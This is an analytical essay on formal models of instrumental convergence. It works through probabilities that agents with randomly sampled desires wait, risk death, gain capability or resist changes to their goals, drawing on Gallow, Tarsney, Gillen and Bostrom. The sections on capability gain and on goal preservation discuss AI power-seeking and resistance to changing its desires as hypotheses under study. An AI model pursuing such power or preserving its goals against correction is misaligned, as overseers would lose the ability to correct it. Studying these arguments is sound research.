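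The bias towards waiting requires the prizes to be alike in how much their values vary, as they are under normal sampling. Random sampling in Gallow's sense is not enough, although he states the result for the sophisticated chooser in those terms. It requires every world to have the same expected value but allows some values to vary more than others. Suppose the agent finds prize a either wonderful or terrible, with equal odds, and finds all the other prizes close to average. Then a is the best prize half of the time, however many others there are, so the agent waits with probability one half.

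Assuming independence causes trouble when some outcomes are nearly the same. Suppose the agent can take prize a now, or wait and choose prize b wrapped in a ribbon of any of 99 colours. If the values of the 100 worlds are independent and have the same distribution, the agent waits with probability 0.99. But an agent that hardly cares about ribbons is in effect choosing between two prizes, so the probability is close to one half. Readers of Gallow's draft objected to independence because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. So before counting the later outcomes an act leaves open, we have to decide which differences the agent is likely to care about.

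The symmetry can also come from the order of the prizes. If someone shuffles them before the game begins, the agent's favourite is equally likely to come on any day, whatever the agent desires, so the first prize is the favourite with probability 1/n. The agent may know the order, in which case 1/n is the prediction of an observer who does not know which prize comes first.

### When waiting has a price

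Prizes often lose value with delay, and Gallow's claim is only about what happens "all else equal". To include a cost, we can subtract a fixed amount from the value of every world in which the agent waits. (This is an assumption about what the agent wants, and it breaks the condition that every world has the same expected value.)

Suppose the values come from the same bell curve and the agent pays a cost of one standard deviation, once, if it waits on the first day. With two prizes, it waits only if b is better than a by more than one standard deviation. The difference between two independent values has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability is 1 − Φ(1/√2), or about 0.24. With ten prizes, the probability is

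1 − ∫ φ(x) · Φ(x + 1)⁹ dx,

which is about 0.66. Here x is how far the value of a lies above the mean, in standard deviations, and Φ(x + 1)⁹ is the chance that none of the other nine prizes beats a by more than the cost.

The number of prizes matters so much because the best of many is usually good. The best of nine is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, which more than makes up for the early act's disadvantage. A single remaining prize is no better than the mean on average, so that disadvantage usually makes the early act the worse choice.

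| Prizes | No cost | Cost paid once, normal values | Cost paid every day, normal values | Cost paid once, uniform values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

Each entry is the probability of waiting on the first day, with a penalty for waiting of one standard deviation. If that penalty applied to every day the agent waits, the later prizes would hardly matter, because the tenth prize would have to be better than the first by nine standard deviations to make up for the wait.

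The last column uses a uniform distribution, in which each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Tarsney says this distribution would make exact probabilities calculable, but leaves the calculations to future research. The standard deviation is about 0.29. An agent that values prize a above 0.71 will not wait, however many prizes are left, because none of them can be worth more than 1, which is less than one standard deviation above a. The probability of waiting therefore never passes 0.71. If values are normally distributed, the probability does tend to 1 as prizes are added, though slowly, because a very long list will contain a prize with an extremely high value.

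So once waiting has a drawback, symmetry between the prizes no longer determines the probability that the agent waits. Tarsney's contrast between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please shows how much this probability can vary even when both cases treat the prizes symmetrically. Suppose an agent finds nine of ten prizes almost equally good and one bad, and each prize is equally likely to be the bad one. If the drawback of waiting outweighs the small differences among the good prizes, the agent waits only when a is the bad one, with probability 0.1. An agent that wants just one of the ten prizes waits with probability 0.9, even if the drawback is considerable.

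An agent may also dislike or enjoy waiting for its own sake. If the two attitudes are equally likely, the bias towards waiting shrinks but does not reverse. Suppose we add the same amount t to the value of every world in which the agent waits, and draw t from a bell curve centred on zero and as wide as the curve for the prizes. With ten prizes, the probability of waiting falls from 0.9 to about 0.83. However widely t varies, the probability never falls below one half, because prize b plus t is as likely as not to beat a, and the other prizes can only raise the probability. For an agent with very strong feelings about waiting, the probability is close to one half, because the agent hardly cares which prize it gets. Tarsney similarly says that if we don't know an agent's desires, we have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so a bias towards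 more powerful positions might remain.

Longer lists also take more thought, which is one reason Gallow gives for doubting that extra options are always useful. His model leaves this effort out because the agent already knows how much it values every world. If the agent had to work out those values, the benefit of adding prizes would fall quickly. With normally distributed values, a second prize raises the average value of the best prize by 0.56 standard deviations, while a tenth raises it by only 0.05. If considering each prize took away 0.1 standard deviations of value, and the agent had to choose the list's length in advance, a list of six would be best. A longer list would do no harm if the agent could ignore the extra prizes, but the agent would have no reason to wait for prizes it wasn't going to consider.

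### A game with no last day

As the list of prizes grows, 1 − 1/n tends to 1, which suggests that an agent with an endless list is certain to wait. But if the prizes' values are independent and normal, then under almost every desire function each prize has a better one later in the list. However long the agent has waited, holding out for a better prize beats taking the one on offer, and an agent that always holds out gets nothing.

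The rules for rational choice do not help an agent who can always wait for a better prize. Every plan that takes a prize is worse than some plan that takes a later one, so no plan has the highest expected utility and a resolute chooser has no best plan to adopt. A sophisticated chooser cannot work backwards from the last choice, because there isn't one. Gallow avoids the problem by assuming finitely many worlds, and Tarsney by considering only finite decision trees.

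A fixed penalty for each day of waiting also solves the problem. As the list gets longer, the best prize so far improves more and more slowly, while the total penalty rises by the same amount each day, so some prize is worth the most after the penalty is subtracted. With a penalty of one standard deviation a day, the agent waits on the first day with probability 0.27, the same as with a list of ten. Economists who study saving also face endless horizons. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* uses a recursive formula for an endless series of consumption choices, in which passing shocks change the decision maker's tastes.

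### Agents that do not know what they will want

The agent in Take or Wait knows its own desires. If it waits, that is because it already has a particular prize in mind, and it would give up all the others for a tiny gain. The prediction is biased towards waiting because the observer does not know which prize the agent has in mind, not because the agent likes to keep its options open.

An extra option can be worth more to an agent that is unsure of its own future tastes than to one that knows them. Economists have written about this at least since Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). Suppose you are booking a hotel, and tomorrow you will want either to swim or to read, with equal probability. Doing what you want is worth 10 and doing the other thing is worth 0. A hotel with only a pool or only a library is worth 5 to you now, while a hotel with both is worth 10. If you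 already knew that you would want to swim, the library would add nothing.

The standard treatment is by Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considers a person who ranks sets of objects, knowing that they will later choose one object from the set they get. The person has a preference for flexibility if every set is at least as good as each of its subsets. They may also like two sets combined better than either one alone, as with the two hotels. Kreps adds one consistency condition: if adding some objects to a set makes no difference, then adding them to a larger set that contains it makes no difference either. He proves that such a person ranks sets as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. We can write the value of a set A as

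V(A) = Σ p(s) · max U(x, s), summing over possible tastes s,

where the maximum is over the objects x in A, and U(x, s) is the value of x to someone with tastes s.

Like Kreps's agent, Gallow's sophisticated chooser values a position by the best thing it can get from it. But Kreps's agent averages over tastes that it might turn out to have, so it may give something up to keep nine prizes available even though it will end up with only one. In Take or Wait, the agent already knows what it wants, and only the observer has to average over possible desires. Gallow's agent will therefore give something up only for its favourite prize.

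A preference for flexibility applies only to comparisons between a set and its own subsets. On the first day, the agent chooses between a and a set of prizes that does not include a, so a preference for flexibility alone would not predict that the agent waits. Someone who values flexibility might still prefer a to all the other prizes. The figure of 0.9 comes from the further assumption that a is no more likely to be the favourite than any other prize.

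### Risking death for more choices

In Take or Wait, an agent that waits is sure to get its later choices, but in many other cases an agent gets them only if all goes well. Nehring (1999) extended Kreps's approach to acts where chance determines which set of options the agent will choose from, and characterised a preference for "more opportunities in expectation".

The bias towards later choices favours acts that might lead to more choices, and those acts can be dangerous. Gallow gave an example in reply to a reader of the draft, who had suggested that this bias implies a bias towards self-preservation. At each stage, an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives the round, it faces the same two options again. Gallow claims that an agent with normally sampled desires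 is much more likely to start by playing than to take the safe option.

Gallow also claims that the resolute agent plays more often than the sophisticated one. He considers a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any contingency plan. Most plans begin with playing, because the agent could plan to stop after one round, two, three and so on, while only one plan is to never play.

We can check this by working out a short version. Suppose the agent has at most two chances to play. There are five worlds, and we can write their values as follows: s₀ for taking the safe option at once, d₁ for dying in the first round, s₁ for surviving it and then stopping, d₂ for dying in the second round, and s₂ for surviving both. The three plans have these expected utilities:

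- never play: s₀
- play once: (1/6)d₁ + (5/6)s₁
- play twice: (1/6)d₁ + (5/36)d₂ + (25/36)s₂

The last two plans can lead to the same world, because an agent that dies in the first round dies in the same way whether or not it meant to play again. A high d₁ raises the expected utility of both plans, so their expected utilities are correlated and Proposition 4 does not apply directly.

Suppose that all five values are independent draws from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the safe option if s₀ exceeds the expected utilities of both other plans. The safe option's lead over playing once has a variance of 1 + 1/36 + 25/36, or about 1.72, and its lead over playing twice has a variance of about 1.53. Both leads include s₀ and d₁, so their covariance is 1 + 1/36, and their correlation ρ is about 0.63. The arcsine formula from the single-choice case, 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π,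 gives a probability of about 0.36 that both leads are positive. The agent therefore plays first with probability of about 0.64. If the three plans were equally likely, that probability would be 2/3.

| Plan | If all plans were equally likely | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Never play | 33% | 36% |
| Play once, then stop | 33% | 33% |
| Play twice | 33% | 31% |

The calculation holds for both resolute and sophisticated agents, because this tree meets the three conditions under which the two rules agree. A sophisticated agent plays first if (1/6)d₁ plus 5/6 of the value of the better continuation exceeds s₀, which happens exactly when at least one of the two playing plans beats the safe one. Gallow finds a difference between the agents only by assuming that the resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any plan, which normal sampling does not imply. Some other distribution of desires might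 make the plans equally likely, but then a sophisticated agent would also play first with probability 2/3.

The result would barely change if each world recorded the agent's plan, so that no two plans could lead to the same world. With two chances to play and independent values, a resolute agent would still play first with probability of about 0.64.

The gap between counting plans and calculating grows with the length of the game.

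| Chances to play | If all plans were equally likely | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Very many | close to 1 | about 0.76 |

With k chances to play, there are k + 1 plans, and k of them begin by playing, so counting plans gives k/(k + 1). The calculated figure levels off because the agent is less and less likely to reach the later rounds. The chance of surviving ten rounds is about 16 per cent, so a plan to play ten times spreads most of its probability over ten different deaths. Its expected utility is therefore seldom far enough above the mean to beat the safe option when s₀ is high. In Take or Wait, the agent can reach the tenth prize with certainty, so that prize counts for as much as the second.

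In his replies to readers, Gallow described two competing biases. An act that leads to more choices begins more plans, which makes it more likely to be chosen, but those plans may leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He said he did not know which bias would be stronger in a reader's complicated example. In the roulette game the first is stronger, since an agent with many chances to play is about three times as likely to start playing as to take the safe option. Gallow is therefore right about the direction of the bias and wrong only in his comparison between the two kinds of chooser.

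### What the roulette game leaves out

An agent that starts by playing may still survive. In the game with two chances to play, the plan of playing once carries a 1/6 risk of death, and the plan of playing twice carries an 11/36 risk. The agent starts by playing 64 per cent of the time, but weighting these risks by the probabilities of the plans gives about a 15 per cent chance that it dies.

The result also depends on treating each death as a separate world whose value is independent of the value of any other death. An agent that cares only about whether it is alive at the end takes the safe option if it prefers to live, and plays as often as it can if it prefers to die. If the two preferences are equally likely, it plays in the first round with probability one half, however many rounds the game has. Real agents might fall between this case and complete independence, with strong views about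 death in general and weaker ones about when it comes.

The game also doesn't account for agents that usually prefer not to die. Suppose we keep independent normal values but lower the average value of each world in which the agent dies by two standard deviations. With two chances to play, the probability of playing first falls from 0.64 to 0.49. Even modest evidence that the agent prefers to live would justify this adjustment, but someone maximally ignorant about the agent's desires would have no basis for it.

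The bias towards playing also arises because the safe option is unusual in keeping the agent alive but leaving it nothing more to decide. Suppose instead that the agent has one chance to play, and that it can choose among ten outcomes if it takes the safe option. If it plays, it can choose among ten other outcomes if it survives, but gets a single outcome if it dies. If the outcomes' values are independent and normally distributed, the agent now plays with a probability below 0.4, because both acts can lead to ten options but playing risks losing them. When an agent must stay alive to have later choices, the bias towards having them therefore favours survival.

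## Gaining capability before using it

In Take or Wait and the roulette game, the first act determines which options the agent will have later. Many of the means on Bostrom's list, such as better tools or bigger budgets, instead change how much the agent's later acts can achieve, and the agent has to spend time getting them before it can use them. Someone with a pile of earth to move can start at once with their hands, or spend the morning making a shovel. The question is whether an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants should expect it to gain capability first.

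### An argument about the first act

Gallow posted a draft of his paper online in June 2023 and asked for comments. Gillen responded with a long criticism, which appears in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies* on the AI Alignment Forum. He complained that none of the draft's models contained an act like the ones on Bostrom's list. He thought convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, so results about a single choice have no bearing on it. He also thought the game with the paperclips and the predictor was a distraction.

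In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gallow answered that he wanted to prove things about every decision rather than model a particular one. He said he started with single choices because they are easier, and used the predictor only to explain how resolute and sophisticated choosers differ.

Gillen had also proposed a model in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent acts at each of a million time steps. Ordinary acts make small edits to the list. Other acts stand in for cognitive enhancement, technology and resources. Intelligence lets the agent predict the effects of its edits more precisely, technology makes the edits larger or changes what they do, and resources can be spent later to get more control. The agent's desires assign a value to the whole history of the list, which is a billion numbers long. These desires are drawn at random from a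 Gaussian process, which means that the values of any finite set of histories follow a joint normal distribution. It seemed clear to Gillen that more control over the list would be very valuable for the vast majority of these desires, so most agents would build up their capabilities early and use them later.

Gallow was "not at all confident" about what would happen in this model. He was sure only that a resolute agent with randomly sampled desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two contingency plans. This was the example where he couldn't say which of two competing biases would be stronger, the bias towards acts that begin more plans or the bias against plans that leave more to chance.

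Gillen, who wanted to define convergence by the agent's first act, accepted in his second comment that an unknown agent is as likely to prefer a million small edits as an improvement in technology followed by 999,999 amplified edits. But he said that nearly all of the *best* plans could still begin with the improvement. To show that neither of Gallow's biases was needed, he suggested making the model deterministic and giving the agent the same number of acts whether or not it improves its technology. A small edit would change a number by 0.01 and an amplified edit by 0.1.

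Take or Wait shows that Gillen's logic is right, but it doesn't follow that improving technology resembles waiting. Neither Gillen nor Gallow calculated the probability, and Gillen's last suggestion makes part of the calculation easy.

### With both biases removed

Suppose that an edit moves one of the 1,000 numbers up or down by a fixed amount. There are then 2,000 possible edits, and the option of improving technology makes 2,001 acts. If the agent has 2,001 acts at every step, whatever it has done before, then the same number of complete histories begin with each first act. Suppose also that the values of these histories are independent and have the same distribution, as they do under Gallow's normal sampling. Each first act, including improving technology, then has a 1 in 2,001 chance of beginning the best history.

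So removing Gallow's two biases does not reveal a third. Any bias towards improving technology in this model has to come from correlations between the values of different histories. Gillen did not specify any, and a Gaussian process can have strong correlations or none. Gillen remarked that the result depends "a little" on the distribution over desires, but in his deterministic version it depends almost entirely on that distribution.

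His emphasis on the first act also matters. At one point he asked whether the best plans are likely to *contain* the act of improving technology. With a million steps and independent values, the best history almost certainly contains every one of the 2,001 acts somewhere. The chance that it leaves out any particular one is (2000/2001)^1,000,000, a number with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. Every act would therefore count as convergent, whereas Bostrom's argument predicts that the agent will build up its capabilities early.

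### A counter and three days

A much smaller model shows what the answer depends on. A counter starts at 0, and the agent must act on each of three days. It can move the counter up or down by 1 each day, or it can spend the first day on an upgrade, available only then, and move the counter up or down by 3 on each of the other two days. The model involves no chance, so resolute and sophisticated choosers will do the same thing.

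The counter can end at −3, −1, 1 or 3 without the upgrade, and at −6, 0 or 6 with it. The two sets don't overlap, because the sum of three odd steps is odd and the sum of two is even.

Suppose first that the agent cares only about where the counter ends, and that its values for the seven positions are independent and have the same distribution. Each position is then equally likely to be the favourite. Three of them require the upgrade, so the agent upgrades with probability 3/7.

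Suppose instead that the agent wants the counter to end as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −6 and 6. The upgrade is best if the target is below −4.5, between −0.5 and 0.5, or above 4.5, because only then is −6, 0 or 6 the nearest reachable position. These stretches have a total length of 4 out of 12, so the probability that upgrading is best is 1/3. An agent that wants to push the counter as far as possible in one direction, up or down, always upgrades, since 6 is further than 3.

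If the upgraded agent keeps its old abilities and can choose steps of 1 or 3, two steps can take it to any even number from −6 to 6. That gives it seven possible positions, compared with four without the upgrade. With independent values, the probability of upgrading rises to 7/11. With a target, each of the four odd positions is nearest only for targets in a stretch of length 1, so the probability of upgrading is 8/12 = 2/3.

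Finally, each world might record the agent's whole path and not just the final position, as in Gillen's model. The agent then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths without the upgrade. With it, the agent has 2 × 2 = 4 paths if each upgraded step must be 3, and 4 × 4 = 16 if each can be 1 or 3. If the paths' values are independent, the probability that the best path includes the upgrade is 4/12 = 1/3 in the first case and 16/24 = 2/3 in the second.

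| What the agent cares about | Upgraded steps of 3 only | Upgraded steps of 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final position, independent values | 3/7 (0.43) | 7/11 (0.64) |
| Being close to a target between −6 and 6 | 1/3 (0.33) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| Going as far as possible in one direction | 1 | 1 |
| Whole path, independent values | 1/3 (0.33) | 2/3 (0.67) |

Each entry is the probability that the agent upgrades on the first day. Whether a probability such as 3/7 is a bias depends on how we count the alternatives, so the probabilities are more informative than whether we call them biases. The agent has three possible first acts (up, down and upgrade), so by Gillen's definition any probability above 1/3 is a bias towards upgrading. If we count moving up and moving down as one act, the threshold is 1/2, which 3/7 doesn't reach. In Gillen's own model the threshold is 1/2,001.

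### More places to go, or the same number further apart

The two columns differ because of how the upgrade changes the set of worlds the agent can reach. Steps of 3 spread the possible final positions further apart but don't increase their number. This is no advantage if every position is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, since 6 is then no more likely to be the favourite than 3. Being able to choose between steps of 1 and 3 does help, because it adds positions.

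This holds even if the upgrade takes no time. An agent that takes three steps of 3 can end at −9, −3, 3 or 9, and one that takes three steps of 1 can end at −3, −1, 1 or 3. Each set has two positions the other lacks. With independent values, the agent is as likely to want the upgrade as not, although most people would say that the upgraded agent is more powerful. If the instant upgrade also allows steps of 1, the agent can reach ten positions, including the original four. It then loses nothing by upgrading, and it gains whenever its favourite is one of the six new positions, which is 60 per cent of the time.

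The second column of the table breaks Gillen's rule that the upgrade should leave the number of acts unchanged, because the upgraded agent chooses among four steps a day and the other agent chooses between two. So Gallow's first bias, towards acts that begin more plans, applies there. But the number of reachable worlds can also rise while the number of plans stays the same. Suppose the upgraded step has to be 3 on the second day and 1 on the third. The agent still has four upgraded plans, as in the first column, but they now all end in different places (−4, −2, 2 and 4), and the probability of upgrading rises from 3/7 to 1/2.

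### The cost of a day

The one-day upgrade takes up a third of this game, whereas Gillen's agent would give up one step in a million. The next table shows the results for longer games. The target is now equally likely to be anywhere the upgraded agent can reach, which is between −27 and 27 in a ten-day game.

| What the agent cares about | Upgraded steps | 3 days | 10 days | Very many days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
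| Final position, independent | 3 only | 0.43 | 0.48 | close to 0.50 |
| Final position, independent | 1 or 3 | 0.64 | 0.72 | close to 0.75 |
| Target | 3 only | 0.33 | 0.61 | about 0.72 |
| Target | 1 or 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | about 0.83 |
| Whole path, independent | 3 only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Whole path, independent | 1 or 3 | 0.67 | above 0.99 | close to 1 |

With n days, n steps of 1 can reach n + 1 positions and n − 1 steps of 3 can reach n positions, so the value in the first row is n/(2n + 1). This approaches one half as n grows but never reaches it. An agent whose desires treat every position alike therefore gains no advantage from making its steps bigger, however long the game lasts.

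For the agent with a target, the lost day matters less as the game gets longer, and in return the agent can reach farther targets. In a long game, about two thirds of the possible targets are too far away to reach with steps of 1. For closer targets, small steps are usually better, because an agent that can take only steps of 3 can't always stop as close to the target.

The agent may also care about time for its own sake. For Gallow's milk-fetching agent, losing a day is worth it only if the upgrade makes the errand faster overall. The counter also leaves out growth, since its agent can upgrade only once. In models of resource growth, an early gain can be used to make further gains.

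Even in a long game, the upgrade is not attractive to agents with modest desires. If the target in the three-day game always lies between −3 and 3, within reach of small steps, an upgraded agent limited to steps of 3 would do better only for targets within 0.5 of zero. The probability of upgrading is therefore 1/6.

### When the results are unpredictable

Gillen's model assumes that chance plays no role. Gallow could fairly reply that new technology and better minds are unpredictable, so his second bias applies to them in practice. This bias could be severe in the counter game. Suppose the final positions have independent normal values, but each upgraded plan could end in any of a vast number of equally likely worlds. Good and bad worlds would nearly cancel out, so every upgraded plan would have an expected utility close to the average. The agent would upgrade only if it valued all four ordinary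 positions below average, which has a probability of 1/16.

That is an extreme case, and for cognitive enhancement the bias may even run the other way. Gallow's argument that enhancement leaves more to chance does not allow for an agent that is unsure which act it will choose but quite sure what it will get. Suppose there are two doors with a different prize behind each, and the agent doesn't know which prize is where. It can open a door now and leave the prize to chance, or first spend time becoming clever enough to work out where the prizes are. If it chooses enhancement, it doesn't yet know which door it will open, but it knows that it will get the prize it prefers.

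Suppose the four possible worlds differ in the prize and in whether the agent enhanced itself first, and their values are independent draws from the same bell curve. The expected utility of opening a door now is the average of two of these values, while that of enhancing first is the higher of the other two. By the arcsine formula from the single-choice case, the agent opens a door at once with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.30, and enhances itself first with probability about 0.70.

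Here enhancement leaves less to chance and also gives the agent a real choice, so Gallow's two biases both favour it. They conflict when the improved agent still can't control what happens, or when nobody can predict what the improvement will do. Both kinds of case exist, and Gallow's remark covers only the second.

### Similar worlds and similar values

The third row of the first table has a probability of 1 in both columns, and wanting the counter to be as high as possible is an ordinary desire. But agents with such desires almost never occur under independence, because the chance that seven independent values steadily rise or fall from −6 to 6 is 2/7!, or 1 in 2,520. Nearly all the desire functions in that model jump up and down from one position to the next, so an agent that loves 3 may well hate 1 and be indifferent to 0.

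One of the readers who objected to independence in Gallow's draft thought the condition was "very strongly violated in practice" and suggested a Gaussian process with a nontrivial covariance function. Covariance measures how far two uncertain quantities vary together. It is positive if they tend to be above average together, negative if one tends to be above average when the other is below, and zero if they are independent. A covariance function gives this number for every pair of worlds, so it can express the idea that someone who learns that an agent would love to have 1,000 stamps should expect it to be fond of 1,001.

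The simplest way to try this on the counter is to let the agent's desires form a wave. The value of a position rises and falls smoothly along the number line, and the pattern repeats after a distance L. We draw the wave's height and the location of its peak at random so that every position's value follows the same bell curve. All positions then have the same average value and the same spread, as before, but their values are no longer independent. If L is 24, for example, the values of neighbouring positions have a correlation of 0.97, those of positions 6 apart are uncorrelated, and those of positions 12 apart are exactly opposite.

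The agent wants the position nearest to a peak. If upgraded steps must be 3, one of the four positions it can reach without upgrading is the nearest for peaks along a total length of 8, so the probability of upgrading is 1 − 8/L for any L of at least 12. If upgraded steps can be 1 or 3, that length is 4 and the probability is 1 − 4/L.

| Length of the wave | Upgraded steps of 3 only | Upgraded steps of 1 or 3 |
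|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

This confirms Gillen's main point in a case where both of Gallow's biases are absent. In the first column, the model is deterministic and the upgrade doesn't change the number of acts, yet with a long wave the agent upgrades 90 per cent of the time. Even without independence, any plan has an even chance of being preferred to another that ends in a different place, because turning a wave upside down gives another wave that is just as likely.

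The figure is high because a long wave looks almost like a straight slope over the short distance the agent can cover. If up is better than down, then further up is usually better still, so the agent wants more reach. With a short wave, a peak is probably nearby, and the agent needs the upgrade less. Independent values gave 3/7 in the first column, the same as for a wave of length 14. So correlation between similar worlds lowers the probability of upgrading if the wave is between 12 and 14 long, and raises it if the wave is longer.

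Tarsney's weaker assumption, symmetry without independence, allows the values to be correlated, but every pair must have the same correlation, so learning how much the agent likes 0 reveals no more about 1 than about 6. The wave violates this condition. Under any distribution that satisfies the assumption and gives ties probability zero, the figures for final positions remain 3/7 and 7/11. Tarsney assumes symmetry to avoid favouring some outcomes over others, but that reason doesn't exclude the wave, which favours no outcome either. The wave favours patterns of desire in which neighbouring numbers have similar values.

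One can fairly question whether we are entitled to favour those patterns. When readers challenged his distribution, Gallow replied that it was the most natural one he could think of and asked them for a better one. Finding one is hard because a covariance function has to specify which worlds are similar, and similarity depends on what one cares about. Take an agent that cares only whether the counter ends on an odd or an even number. For this agent, 1 resembles 3 and has nothing in common with 2. It upgrades if it prefers even numbers and not if it prefers odd ones, so the probability that it upgrades is one half in both versions of the game. An agent that cares mainly about whether it upgraded also upgrades with a probability close to one half, for the same reason that strong feelings about waiting weaken the bias in Take or Wait.

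Still, assuming that an agent's values for different worlds are independent is not neutral. It means being nearly certain that the agent cares about no simple feature of the world, because a desire for stamps, digits of pi or even numbers would link the values of a great many worlds. Every final goal that Bostrom and Gallow give as an example is a desire of this kind. The orthogonality thesis can't justify the assumption either, because it implies only that desires that track no simple feature are possible. The objection therefore succeeds against using independent values to describe what unknown agents are like, and the low figures in the tables are much weaker evidence about how such agents would act.

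To conclude that the agent will probably upgrade first, we must also assume that its desires vary over a larger scale than it can cover without the upgrade, so that the worlds it likes best are mostly out of reach. This is plausible for an agent that wants as much as possible of something, such as Bostrom's example of an agent that calculates the decimals of pi, but false for one that wants a quart of milk.

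## Keeping or changing one's own desires

In the counter game, the agent wants the same thing on all three days. An agent that can change its own desires has another way to affect its later choices, because what it wants tomorrow will determine what it does tomorrow. The usual argument is that such an agent will leave its desires alone. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function will never choose an act that it expects to alter the function, since it would then stop maximising the original one. There are exceptions to this, some of them simple, but Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires, and he calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

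### One result against a choice of two

In Gallow's example, an agent first decides whether to keep its desires or adopt new ones, and then chooses between a and b. It knows that the new desires would make it choose a.

In the small-world version, the agent cares only about whether it ends up with a or b. Half of the time it prefers a, and then it is indifferent between keeping and changing, because it will get a either way. The other half of the time it prefers b, which it can get only by keeping its desires. So it sometimes prefers to keep them and never prefers to change them. (Ties are common here because the two courses can lead to exactly the same world.)

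In the grand-world version, the agent may also care about whether its desires changed. It can keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. The model contains a fourth world, in which the agent changes its desires and gets b, but the agent can't reach it because the new desires would choose a. It therefore keeps its desires if

max(D(keep, a), D(keep, b)) > D(change, a).

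Gallow says only that the probability of this is more than one half. If the three values are independent and have the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three require the agent to keep its desires, so the probability is 2/3. With m later options, m of the m + 1 worlds require this, and the probability is m/(m + 1).

As in Take or Wait, the agent compares one world with the best of several. Changing its desires leads to one world, as taking the first prize does, while keeping them lets the agent choose among several. If m is 1, the agent has nothing left to choose and the bias disappears.

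As in that game, the exact figure requires identical distributions. Under random sampling alone, the probability with two later options can be anywhere from 1/2 to just under 3/4. It is 1/2, and so not even more than one half, if the agent finds the changed world either wonderful or terrible and the other two close to average. It approaches 3/4 if the agent's value for the changed world is always close to average, because the agent then changes its desires only when both of the other worlds are below average.

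Independence is also questionable, because an agent that loves a will probably still like a after a change of desires. Suppose instead that the value of each world is the value of the option plus some liking or dislike for having changed. If the agent cares only faintly about the change, this only breaks the ties in the small-world version, half in favour of keeping its desires and half in favour of changing them. With m equally likely favourites, the agent then keeps its desires with probability 1 − 1/(2m).

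| Later options | Independent values | Faint feelings about the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Here, a more realistic assumption about similar worlds makes the bias stronger, but strong feelings about the change would weaken it. With two options and normally distributed values, the probability falls to 0.625 if the agent's feelings about changing vary as much as its preference between a and b, and approaches 1/2 if they vary much more.

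The agent might not know what its new desires would be. If they are equally likely to make it choose a or b, changing is worth the average value of two worlds, and keeping is worth the higher value of two others. This is the same comparison as in the two-door example, where the agent could open a door at random or first work out what was behind each. With independent normal values, the agent keeps its desires with a probability of about 0.70.

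All these figures assume that the agent's new desires would govern its later choice, as a sophisticated chooser expects. A resolute chooser, which keeps to its plan whatever it comes to want, could change its desires and still take b, as could an agent able to bind itself to take b. Either agent could then reach all four worlds, two by keeping its desires and two by changing them, and with independent, identically distributed values it would keep them with probability 1/2. The bias Gallow found therefore goes away for agents that can follow a plan in this way, though one may doubt whether an agent has really changed its desires if the new ones make no difference to what it does.

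### When changing is the better course

Gallow gives an example in which an agent has no instrumental reason to keep its desires. The agent will repeatedly push one of two buttons, and it now wants only to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing either button makes it want only to push the other one as many times as possible. The agent can therefore keep its present desire only by pushing the right button, which it doesn't want to push.

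Suppose it has three pushes. If it starts with the left button, it will then want to push the right one, do so, and want to push the left one again. That gives two left pushes out of three. If it starts with the right button, it keeps its desire but has used up a push, and backward induction shows that it will manage only one left push in the remaining two. With two pushes, both ways of starting give one left push. In general, starting with the left button gives one more left push if the number of pushes is odd and the same number if it is even. So Gallow's remark that changing is the best means holds strictly for odd numbers, and for even numbers changing is no worse. (A resolute agent would ignore its changing desires and push the left button every time.)

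Other exceptions are less contrived. Bostrom noted that an agent might change its goals to make a better impression on others who can inspect them, or because it has a final goal of becoming a different sort of agent. Someone might also pay the agent to change its desires. We can represent the payment by adding a fixed amount to the value of every world in which the agent does so.

With two later options and independent normal values, a payment worth one standard deviation lowers the probability of keeping the agent's desires from 0.67 to about 0.37. A payment of a little over half a standard deviation makes keeping and changing them equally likely. The payment has less effect when the agent has more later options. With nine options, a payment of one standard deviation lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.66, the same as the probability of waiting in the ten-prize game when waiting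 loses one standard deviation of value.

Even the smallest payment for changing desires overturns the small-world result, which looks stronger because no desires there favour a change. The agent that prefers a was indifferent without the payment and now takes it. With any payment, the agent changes its desires at least half of the time, and with a payment of one standard deviation it keeps them only 24 per cent of the time.

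Gallow claims only that an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them "in a great many decisions", which seems appropriately cautious. The bias arises because the agent has several later options, and any benefit attached to changing weakens it.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without making an instrumental mistake, even if it could have kept the goal. If they are right, the usual case for goal preservation fails regardless of the probabilities.

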